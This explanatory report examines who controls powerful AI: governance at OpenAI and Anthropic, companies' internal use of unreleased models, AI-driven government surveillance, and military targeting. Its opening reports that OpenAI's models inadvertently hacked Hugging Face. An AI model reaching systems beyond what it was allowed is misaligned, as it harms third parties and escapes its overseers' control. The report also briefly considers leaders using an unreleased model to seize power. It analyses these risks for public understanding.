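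Good intentions do not prevent every failure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid such an incident, so in Mayer and colleagues' terms this looks like a failure of ability rather than benevolence.

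### Money and influence over the rules

Companies can also try to change what the law requires of them. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

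AI companies are paying for both sides of the argument over regulation, and it is hard to tell how much of either position is conviction and how much is self-interest. A company that wants light regulation may sincerely believe that strict rules would slow useful research. One that wants safety testing may sincerely fear its own technology, and may also know that large firms can afford the tests more easily than small rivals. The 43% of Americans who told Verasight that the companies' proposals mainly benefit the companies may be partly right, even where the proposals are good.

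AI companies can influence regulators without campaign money. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, state attorneys general set conditions that included a duty to focus on safety. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that if OpenAI's structure put off investors, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. OpenAI may never ask. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can go back to officials many times, and they may find it hard to refuse if they believe jobs or national leadership depend on the answer.

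Developers also know more than legislators about what the next generation of models can do, so officials who want to write rules for those models must largely rely on what the companies tell them.

### Models stronger than any on sale

A company's staff can use every frontier model for some time before its release, while customers, academics and most officials cannot. A usage policy doesn't do much to prevent misuse by the company during that time, because it binds customers and the company writes it.

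A company could use a powerful model to find security flaws in other people's systems, trade on financial markets or plan its lobbying. At the extreme, a few of its leaders might try to use it to seize power. The internal use that companies declare most openly is AI research. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. A developer with this plan has a reason to use its best model internally before anyone else can examine it.

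The clearest example of what an unreleased model can give its owner came on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing such models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means switching to different cryptography. Both companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems that same week to speed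 up their move to stronger encryption.

An intelligence service or a criminal gang would highly value secret knowledge of such a weakness, and employees of two private companies had that knowledge for a time.

The companies cited no law, contract or government order that required them to report it. They gave practical reasons, chiefly that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Using the flaws to break into computers or read private messages would have been a crime, but it is much less clear that any law would have stopped the companies from staying silent.

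Their own interests also favoured disclosure. Both companies needed to protect their own systems, and both brought forward their move to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Neither could expect to keep the secret for long, because the other had found weaknesses too and, as they noted, American labs are not the only ones doing research. Both also wanted the government's goodwill. These interests don't make their conduct less responsible, but they do make this a fairly easy test. A harder test would be a discovery that only one company had made and that was profitable only while secret.

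Withholding the methods was reasonable, since a published attack on encryption in everyday use would help attackers first. Anthropic had been more open in July, when the stakes were lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) set out two attacks that affected no system in use, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Both times the company decided for itself what to publish, although in December it consulted the government.

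Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so nobody else can work out how long they waited. They told the US government first, and its NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. Someone in Brazil or Germany has to trust the two companies and also trust an American agency to use the information only for defence.

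### OpenAI's board crisis

If a chief executive wanted to misuse such a discovery, someone would need the power to stop it. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Several AI developers have added people whose job is to put a public mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that they create a conflict with investors.

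The hardest test so far of whether a nonprofit board can restrain an AI company came in November 2023 at OpenAI. The board, which controlled the company and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, and Microsoft and several venture capital firms pressed the board to reinstate him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

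OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it correctly, but they had no control over the people and money the company needed to keep running. Many employees owned valuable shares, and the crisis threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion, so employees who backed Altman were also protecting their own savings. The directors gave the public little explanation at the time. Some have since testified that Altman misled them, and the staff might have reacted differently if they had heard this at the start.

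Fried told Gioino that the guardians had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading safety researchers left. The only earlier case he and Reiter found also ended badly. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided not to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli distributor. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had wanted to prevent.

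Two failures are not enough to condemn the whole idea, especially since one was at an ice cream company rather than an AI company. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers might also have left whatever the board did. But in both cases, guardians with formal authority lost to the people who controlled the business.

In October 2025, OpenAI's operating company became a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. This check is weaker than it looks on paper because nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Fried says that Altman selected the current board. The Foundation could still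 dismiss him, but it would face the same problem as in 2023 if the staff and investors took his side.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, but they chose a different governance structure. The filing of 26 October 2026 sets out its two parts, a Long-Term Benefit Trust and a special share for the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock.

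| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
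| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot use it alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast it and a majority decides, so any four can outvote all the public shareholders combined. If the founders can't form a majority, the special share generally follows the split among Class A votes. Amodei himself owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. Giving away so much weakens the founders' financial motive to cut corners, but it also means they could keep control while bearing very little of the financial loss from a bad decision.

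The trust is meant to represent the public, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four of its five seats were filled in October, by Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. This group looks to thezvi like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees elect their own successors, so no outside group can replace them if they become too close to the company.

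The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the directors it elects, replacing them if necessary until a majority of the board was willing to remove him. The filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, they would have had no formal say in when Anthropic reported the cryptographic weaknesses, except through their choice of directors.

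The trust has not always had a working majority on the board. In early October 2026, one of its four seats on the seven-member board was vacant and the chief executive could break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three, two of whom were Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

Fried and Reiter, writing before the October filing, also reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried thinks this makes Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. That argument is good from an investor's point of view but much less reassuring for the public, since the trust matters most when safety and profit conflict, which is when investors would be most likely to object.

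After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust could not win a long fight against a chief executive backed by most founders and staff. OpenAI's board lost to a similar group in 2023, and Anthropic has in effect given its own founders and employees a formal vote. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told clients and investors who asked that year that the same thing could not happen there. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, "Yes, I think we could" see it happen.

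The balance will change if the founders leave. Their special share lapses 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust would go on choosing most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

### Founder and parent control elsewhere

Other leading developers have no comparable trust or foundation. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot remove him. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it sold shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to the management of the parent company, Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey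 Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through special shares.

Investors have largely accepted this kind of control. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. A controlling founder can resist shareholders whether they want quick profits or more caution. Activists tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue.

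Who leads an AI company may matter more than what its charter requires. A commentary on LexBlog compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon in February 2026. By its account, OpenAI had more elaborate mission governance but did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic had a simpler structure and a leader willing to risk the business. The commentary attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying it negotiated its own limits. If the commentary is right, its conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone outside these companies, because a company loses its leader's conviction when that leader leaves.

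### The case for companies

Defenders of private control can accept all of this and still prefer companies to governments. A company has competitors, it can be sued, its customers and staff can leave, and it has no police or army. These all constrain a company, some much more than others.

Competition works well when customers can see what is wrong. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi attributes this partly to several models that users disliked. The slowdown gave the company a strong reason to make a better model. Competition does much less for people who are not customers, such as someone whose data a criminal steals using a badly guarded model. It can also push all developers to move faster than they would like.

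Courts can impose large costs even on a company whose founder cannot be outvoted, as Meta's settlement suggests. OpenAI faces several lawsuits from families who allege that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, and people can't sue until they know they have been harmed. If a company secretly used an unreleased model to exploit a weakness in encryption, the victims might never find out.

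Large customers can put pressure on an AI company by leaving, as the Pentagon did when it disliked Anthropic's terms. But customers push a company towards whatever they want from the product, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits. If a government wants help with surveillance, the people under surveillance can't apply the same pressure because they aren't the ones buying the product.

Employees may be the strongest internal check today. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of staff protested, and Leike joined a competitor within weeks of leaving OpenAI. But staff do not always push for caution. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI restored a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, and employees who own shares gain from growth as other investors do.

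Employees' power over an AI company also depends on how hard they are to replace. In 2023 OpenAI could hardly have operated if nearly everyone had left. Once AI writes most of a company's code and does much of its research, the company could survive a walkout that would have closed it a few years earlier. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and its plan to automate AI research would reduce its dependence on many of them. Fewer people would also see how the company uses its most capable models, so fewer could object or tell the outside world. The few engineers who still control the computers and the model weights might become more powerful, but a chief executive could choose them for loyalty.

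Formal rights could replace some of the leverage employees would lose if their labour mattered less. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees votes on certain matters, and those votes would still count. But the Class E shares expire when the founders' special share does, and almost all the votes go to employees in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

The best argument for trusting companies with powerful AI is that they have no police or armies. Anthropic cannot arrest its critics or tax people who dislike its products, and a person can usually avoid a company more easily than a state. The argument is weaker for an AI company than for a car maker, because a model that finds flaws in the internet's encryption could give its owner some of the powers of an intelligence agency. Without force, a company is also less able to protect the public from a government that wants its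 technology, because its leaders may refuse to sell but cannot hold out for long against a state prepared to compel them.

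## How governments could use AI against their own people

Governments have police powers that companies lack, and AI could let them read all the information they hold about everyone. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from the United States, where lawsuits and leaks have exposed a good deal, and from China, where economists have studied what the police buy.

### How records lead to arrests

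Domestic surveillance usually has four steps. An agency collects or buys data, and software combines the records into a profile of each person. The software then ranks or flags people, and officials act on the results, for example by visiting someone's home.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to help find people to deport. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes what reporters and court testimony have revealed about it. ELITE draws on government databases, private data brokers and the open internet. It maps possible targets, compiles a dossier on each one and scores how likely their address is to be current. Some addresses reportedly come from the Department of Health and Human Services, so signing up for medical care may have helped officers find some people. ICE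 also appears to use the tool to pick out "target rich" neighbourhoods.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE as a tool that tidies up address data and says it should not be the main basis for any legally significant decision. On that basis, DHS has classed ELITE as not "high impact", which exempts it from federal risk-management rules for AI. Outsiders can't easily check this, because ICE has not disclosed ELITE's exact data sources, its accuracy or how much people review its output. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires, and that some new staff could use the app before passing background checks.

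### What it costs to read a million files

Years ago, phones and cameras made it easy to collect information about people, and computers have long been able to match names across databases, but someone still had to read the results and judge who mattered. Scott Mechowski, a former ICE deputy field office director, says that officers are "drowning in leads and data", according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). In response, ICE has a $100 million plan to place 142 intelligence analysts around the country, who would map the links between people and organisations.

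A rough calculation shows how much AI could change this. Suppose an agency wants to review files on a million people, each containing about 15,000 words of messages, purchases and travel records. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour for each file. A language model processes text in tokens, or fragments of words, and each file comes to about 20,000 tokens. Assume an analyst costs $100 an hour, including overheads, and the model costs $5 per million tokens, including a short summary of each file.

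| | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Work per file | 1 hour | 20,000 tokens |
| Work for a million files | 1 million hours | 20 billion tokens |
| Assumed price | $100 an hour | $5 per million tokens |
| Total cost | $100 million | $100,000 |

If each analyst works 1,800 hours a year, a team of 142 would need almost four years to finish. The model could finish in days if the agency ran enough copies at once. Real prices will differ, but even at ten times the assumed price, the model would cost 1% as much as the analysts.

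The model's judgments could still be poor. Suppose 1,000 of the million people are of real interest, and the model finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,900 people, roughly 11 in 12 of whom would be innocent. The same 142 analysts could check every flagged file in about two weeks. If the agency skips that check to save time, thousands of people may get a visit because of a software error.

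The cost of labour used to protect people who were not suspects from surveillance, because no agency would spend an analyst's time on them. Analysts can also object or leak. Replacing them with AI would weaken that check, and replacing soldiers and officials too would weaken it further. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point about cost in a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car. He wrote that people had expected the police not to record a car's every movement for a very long period, largely because they "simply could not" do so.

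### Searches, warrants and data for sale

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge should grant one only if there is probable cause. But this applies only to what the law counts as a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that police are not conducting a search when a bank gives them a customer's records or a phone company gives them the numbers a customer has dialled. Under this "third-party doctrine", people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a business.

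In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the court made a large exception. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies, using a court order that required less than probable cause. Five of the nine justices held that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. People take their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and can hardly avoid carrying one. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow, and it did not overturn the older cases.

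In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building. The government argued that collecting two hours of location data was too limited to count as a search. The majority disagreed, partly because the data let police reconstruct anyone's movements "with no real effort". Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

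The ruling may do little to help the man who brought the case. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that he will lose anyway, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google has moved users' location data onto their own devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

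Many other companies still collect location data, and agencies can buy it. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes how the data reaches them. Brokers pay app developers to add a small piece of code that reports a phone's location. They can also collect locations from the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a person sees, because the software may send a phone's coordinates to many bidders, and even losing bidders can keep them. Larger brokers combine this data and resell it. One of them, Venntel, has supplied both ICE and Customs and Border Protection. Kash Patel, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), confirmed to senators in March 2026 that his agency also buys commercial data. My Privacy Blog quotes him as saying that it had produced "some valuable intelligence".

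No court appears to have directly decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy people's data from brokers. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency's view that Carpenter does not require one for commercially available data. The argument is that Carpenter concerned records the government forced a company to produce, whereas a broker sells willingly. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) disputes the common assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compares the practice to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant to search a home.

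Tokson's side has had the stronger argument since Chatrie. The justices were protecting a person's interest in their own movements, and that interest is the same whether the government orders a company to hand over the data or pays for it. But the justices did not rule on purchases, and agencies can keep buying the data until a court or Congress addresses the question.

### Section 702 and its lapse

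The government can also search data it has already collected for another purpose. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for an American's communications without a warrant.

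Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continues because court approvals issued before the lapse remain in force until they expire. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026).

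The House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but in June the Senate declined to take up the bill, which also contained an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. Some supporters now want to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law this year.

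The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collection for an American's messages. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress that requiring a second permission for information the government already holds lawfully would be a mistake, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Reformers reply that the government never obtained a warrant for the American's side of the conversation.

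The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. The 2025 figure is about 20 a day, and lower than the number of geofence warrants Google received in 2020, so volume alone would not make it unworkable to require a warrant for each search. A more serious objection is that agents may need to search early in an investigation, before they can show probable cause. Requiring warrants would deliberately bring back some of the labour that AI removes, because an official would have to justify each search to a judge.

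### When surveillance is lawful but hard to accept

An agency could obey the law at every step and still combine data in a way most people would reject. It might hold addresses for health care, buy location data from a broker and search foreign intelligence for an American's messages. Different rules cover each source, and many of them control how the government gets the data rather than what it can learn by combining it.

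The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act comes closer to regulating the combination. Agencies that run a "matching program" must sign a formal agreement, and they must notify people and let them verify the information before acting against them. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish from the public record whether ELITE legally counts as a matching program. They found no sign that the agencies had signed a formal agreement or that ICE had notified the people concerned.

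More than two dozen advocacy groups warned Congress in a November letter that AI is making it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Dario Amodei raised the same objection to letting the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose.

There is a reasonable case for sticking to the law anyway. Officials who refuse to use lawful powers substitute their own judgment for that of elected legislators, and some of these tools help solve terrible crimes. For example, a DHS contract with the facial-recognition company Clearview AI covers finding victims of child sexual abuse. The argument is strongest when legislators have recently considered and approved a practice. It is much weaker for bulk purchases of location data, which Congress has debated for years without settling the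 issue.

### Evidence from China

Researchers know more about how authoritarian governments use facial recognition than about how they use the newest AI models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to protests, and whether it works. MIT News reports that the study used data on 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

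Places that had unrest bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following three months. The unrest may not have caused the purchases, since fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for software. To test this, the researchers predicted unrest from local weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but should have little direct effect on what the police buy. Unrest predicted this way led to similar purchases.

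They then compared how places with different amounts of police AI responded to weather that usually encourages protest. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had more AI. AI that other parts of government had bought made no such difference, which suggests that the police's use of AI was responsible. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer officers afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that surveillance software can replace some of the people who carry out repression.

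The suppliers also gained. A firm that got its first contract from a police agency in an area with above-median unrest was producing about 48.6% more software products within two years, including commercial ones. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, though they do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their unrest data comes from a database built on news reports, so it could miss protests that censors kept out of the news.

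Newer sources show AI being used for more kinds of control, but offer less evidence on whether it works. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) highlights a report, *The Party's AI*, on four areas where the Chinese Communist Party expanded its use of advanced AI most rapidly between 2023 and 2025. Schneier also quotes a summary that calls China the largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) argues that widely available chatbots now offer many components of state surveillance systems, such as mapping a person's social connections and writing the necessary code. It cites Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects banned text online and helps the authorities monitor the people who share it.

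Predicting dissent seems to be harder than recognising a face. In *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, Barnes (2026) reported in June that a Chinese company struggled to build a system for predicting dissent while US restrictions were in place. The restrictions may have caused the trouble, or the task may be very difficult. The Peace Research Institute Oslo is more sceptical about AI's value to dictators in general. Its *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that the effects depend heavily on a country's institutions and civil society, and that autocracies are "not simply collecting a dividend". This is compatible with the protest study, which measured a real effect of one technology but did not show that it keeps a regime in power.

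### Whether public checks hold

Democratic governments answer to people in ways that companies do not. Voters can remove them, courts can overrule them, and journalists can demand their records. These governments also have a duty to the whole population, including people who will never buy anything from an AI company.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which will change who oversees American surveillance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations into many subjects, including surveillance. The new majority will not necessarily want less of it, since senior Democrats support Section 702. Most of the people ICE wants to deport cannot vote, so they have no direct say in who oversees the agency.

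The courts have been a firmer check. Starting in September 2025, the Justice Department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their full voter rolls, which contain confidential personal data. All 26 judges who issued final rulings, including eight Trump appointees, threw the cases out. On 9 October 2026, another judge blocked the department from collecting state voter data and running it through a DHS citizenship database, and the department appealed.

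Kentucky refused to hand over its voters' confidential data, but voting and privacy groups allege that DHS found another way to get it. LPM News' *Lawsuit alleges feds gathered sensitive data on Kentucky voters* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document from July, investigators had "enriched" material from Kentucky and five other states, and it was waiting to be entered into ELITE. No court has ruled on the allegation. The groups got the document through a public records request, which gave them the evidence to go back to court, but no comparable law lets the public see a private company's internal emails.

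Other lawsuits allege that officials put people under surveillance for criticizing the government. Observers of ICE operations in Maine say that agents drove past their homes to intimidate them and put their names in a Palantir case-management system (McKay, 2026, *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*). In Washington, four anonymous critics of ICE are challenging an investigation that has issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to identify social media users. A judge will hear their case in January 2027. Secrecy rules make such subpoenas hard to discover or contest, according to IBTimes UK's *ACLU Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Challenges Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026).

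Secrecy weakens all these checks, and Section 702 is the clearest example. In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, but it approved another year of surveillance. The administration missed its own September deadline to review the ruling for release, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Two senators then asked why anyone should trust the administration to obey the law's other limits.

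The ruling also casts doubt on the official statistics. Patel has told Congress that more than 99% of the FBI's searches comply with the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that if staff did not log their use of the filters as searches, auditors could not check it and the annual count would leave it out. The fall to 7,413 may therefore overstate how much the FBI has improved.

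Officials could also try to authorise surveillance without Congress. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, allowing surveillance to fill the gap. No such order is publicly known, but if a president issued one in secret, the people it affected could hardly challenge it.

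Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, believes software can help prevent government abuse. In a letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* (2026), he argues that detailed permissions can limit what officials see and that audit logs can expose misuse. A well-designed database does record every search far more reliably than a filing cabinet. But the agency decides who gets permission, and a log only helps if someone outside the agency can read it.

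## How armed forces use AI and where it goes wrong

Armed forces use AI mostly on people who can't vote in the country attacking them and have little chance of reaching its courts. Elections and lawsuits, which sometimes restrain domestic surveillance, do little to protect them. Military mistakes also do more harm than police mistakes, since an air force that acts on a wrong address may kill an innocent family rather than just frighten them.

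### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". AI can do some of the work at every stage. The table uses the example of an air force hunting for missile launchers hidden in a town.

| Stage | What AI can do | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sort drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals | Decide where to look |
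| Identifying | Mark objects that look like launchers and compare reports from several sensors | Check doubtful cases |
| Ranking | Order the candidates by importance, certainty and how soon they may move | Set the priorities |
| Approving | Summarise the evidence and estimate how many civilians are nearby | Judge whether an attack is lawful and worth the harm |
| Striking | Guide the weapon and, if it is fully autonomous, choose the target | Launch the weapon, and call it off if they still can |

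An early mistake can go uncorrected through all the later stages. If the software mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, it will then rank the tanker as a target, and the officer who approves the strike may see only a blurred picture labelled "launcher". Even when the weapon is an ordinary bomb, software may have made most of the choices that led to the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

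The US military expects software to take on more targeting work. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without publishing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg News report. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. With such systems, an attack would presumably go ahead unless someone stopped it. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and includes new material on reducing harm to civilians.

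### What is confirmed about recent wars

Project Maven is the best-confirmed case of military AI use. The Pentagon began the programme in 2017 to have software pick out vehicles and people in drone video, which analysts had been watching by eye. Google left in 2018, and other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She said people checked its suggestions.

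Israel's use of AI in Gaza is partly confirmed and partly disputed. The Israeli military has publicly described the Gospel, a system that recommends targets for attack. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported on another system, Lavender, which rated individuals. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that it was right about 90% of the time in a sample that was checked. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

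Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an unsourced estimate in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Most of those drones have had a human pilot, but jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, which gives both sides a strong reason to let software do part of the flying. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack deep inside Russia, people started the strike, while software handled navigation and timing for more than 100 drones and kept them out of each other's way. This account comes from executives at Booz Allen Hamilton and Shield AI, two defence contractors with a commercial interest in autonomy, in ExecutiveBiz's *Defense Executives Call for Unified Autonomy Standards*.

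Observers disagree about whether any army has used drones that can strike independently. WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but that humans remain in control, though very remotely. In the Los Angeles Times's *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used to some extent.

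The public knows least about how the American military used language models in its 2026 operations. The Bloomberg report states that the Pentagon had Anthropic's tools on its classified networks for uses that included Iran operations, but does not describe what tasks they performed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions AI-powered systems in both the Venezuela and Iran operations, without details. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", which leaves open how much it helps people select them.

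An American airstrike killed children at a school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and no public evidence establishes that AI chose the target. Some targeting experts think more automation could prevent errors, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check is inexpensive and can only add a warning, so it is much easier to justify than software that proposes people to kill.

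### Why a human approver may miss errors

Military officials often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person approves each strike. The protection this gives depends on how many targets that person must approve and what evidence they see.

Suppose software flags 1,000 people as enemy fighters with a precision of 90%, meaning that 900 of them are fighters and 100 are not. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can finish the list in under six hours. If properly checking the intelligence behind each name takes two hours, the list takes 2,000 hours, or more than a year for one analyst. A commander who wants results this week therefore has a reason to prefer the 20-second check.

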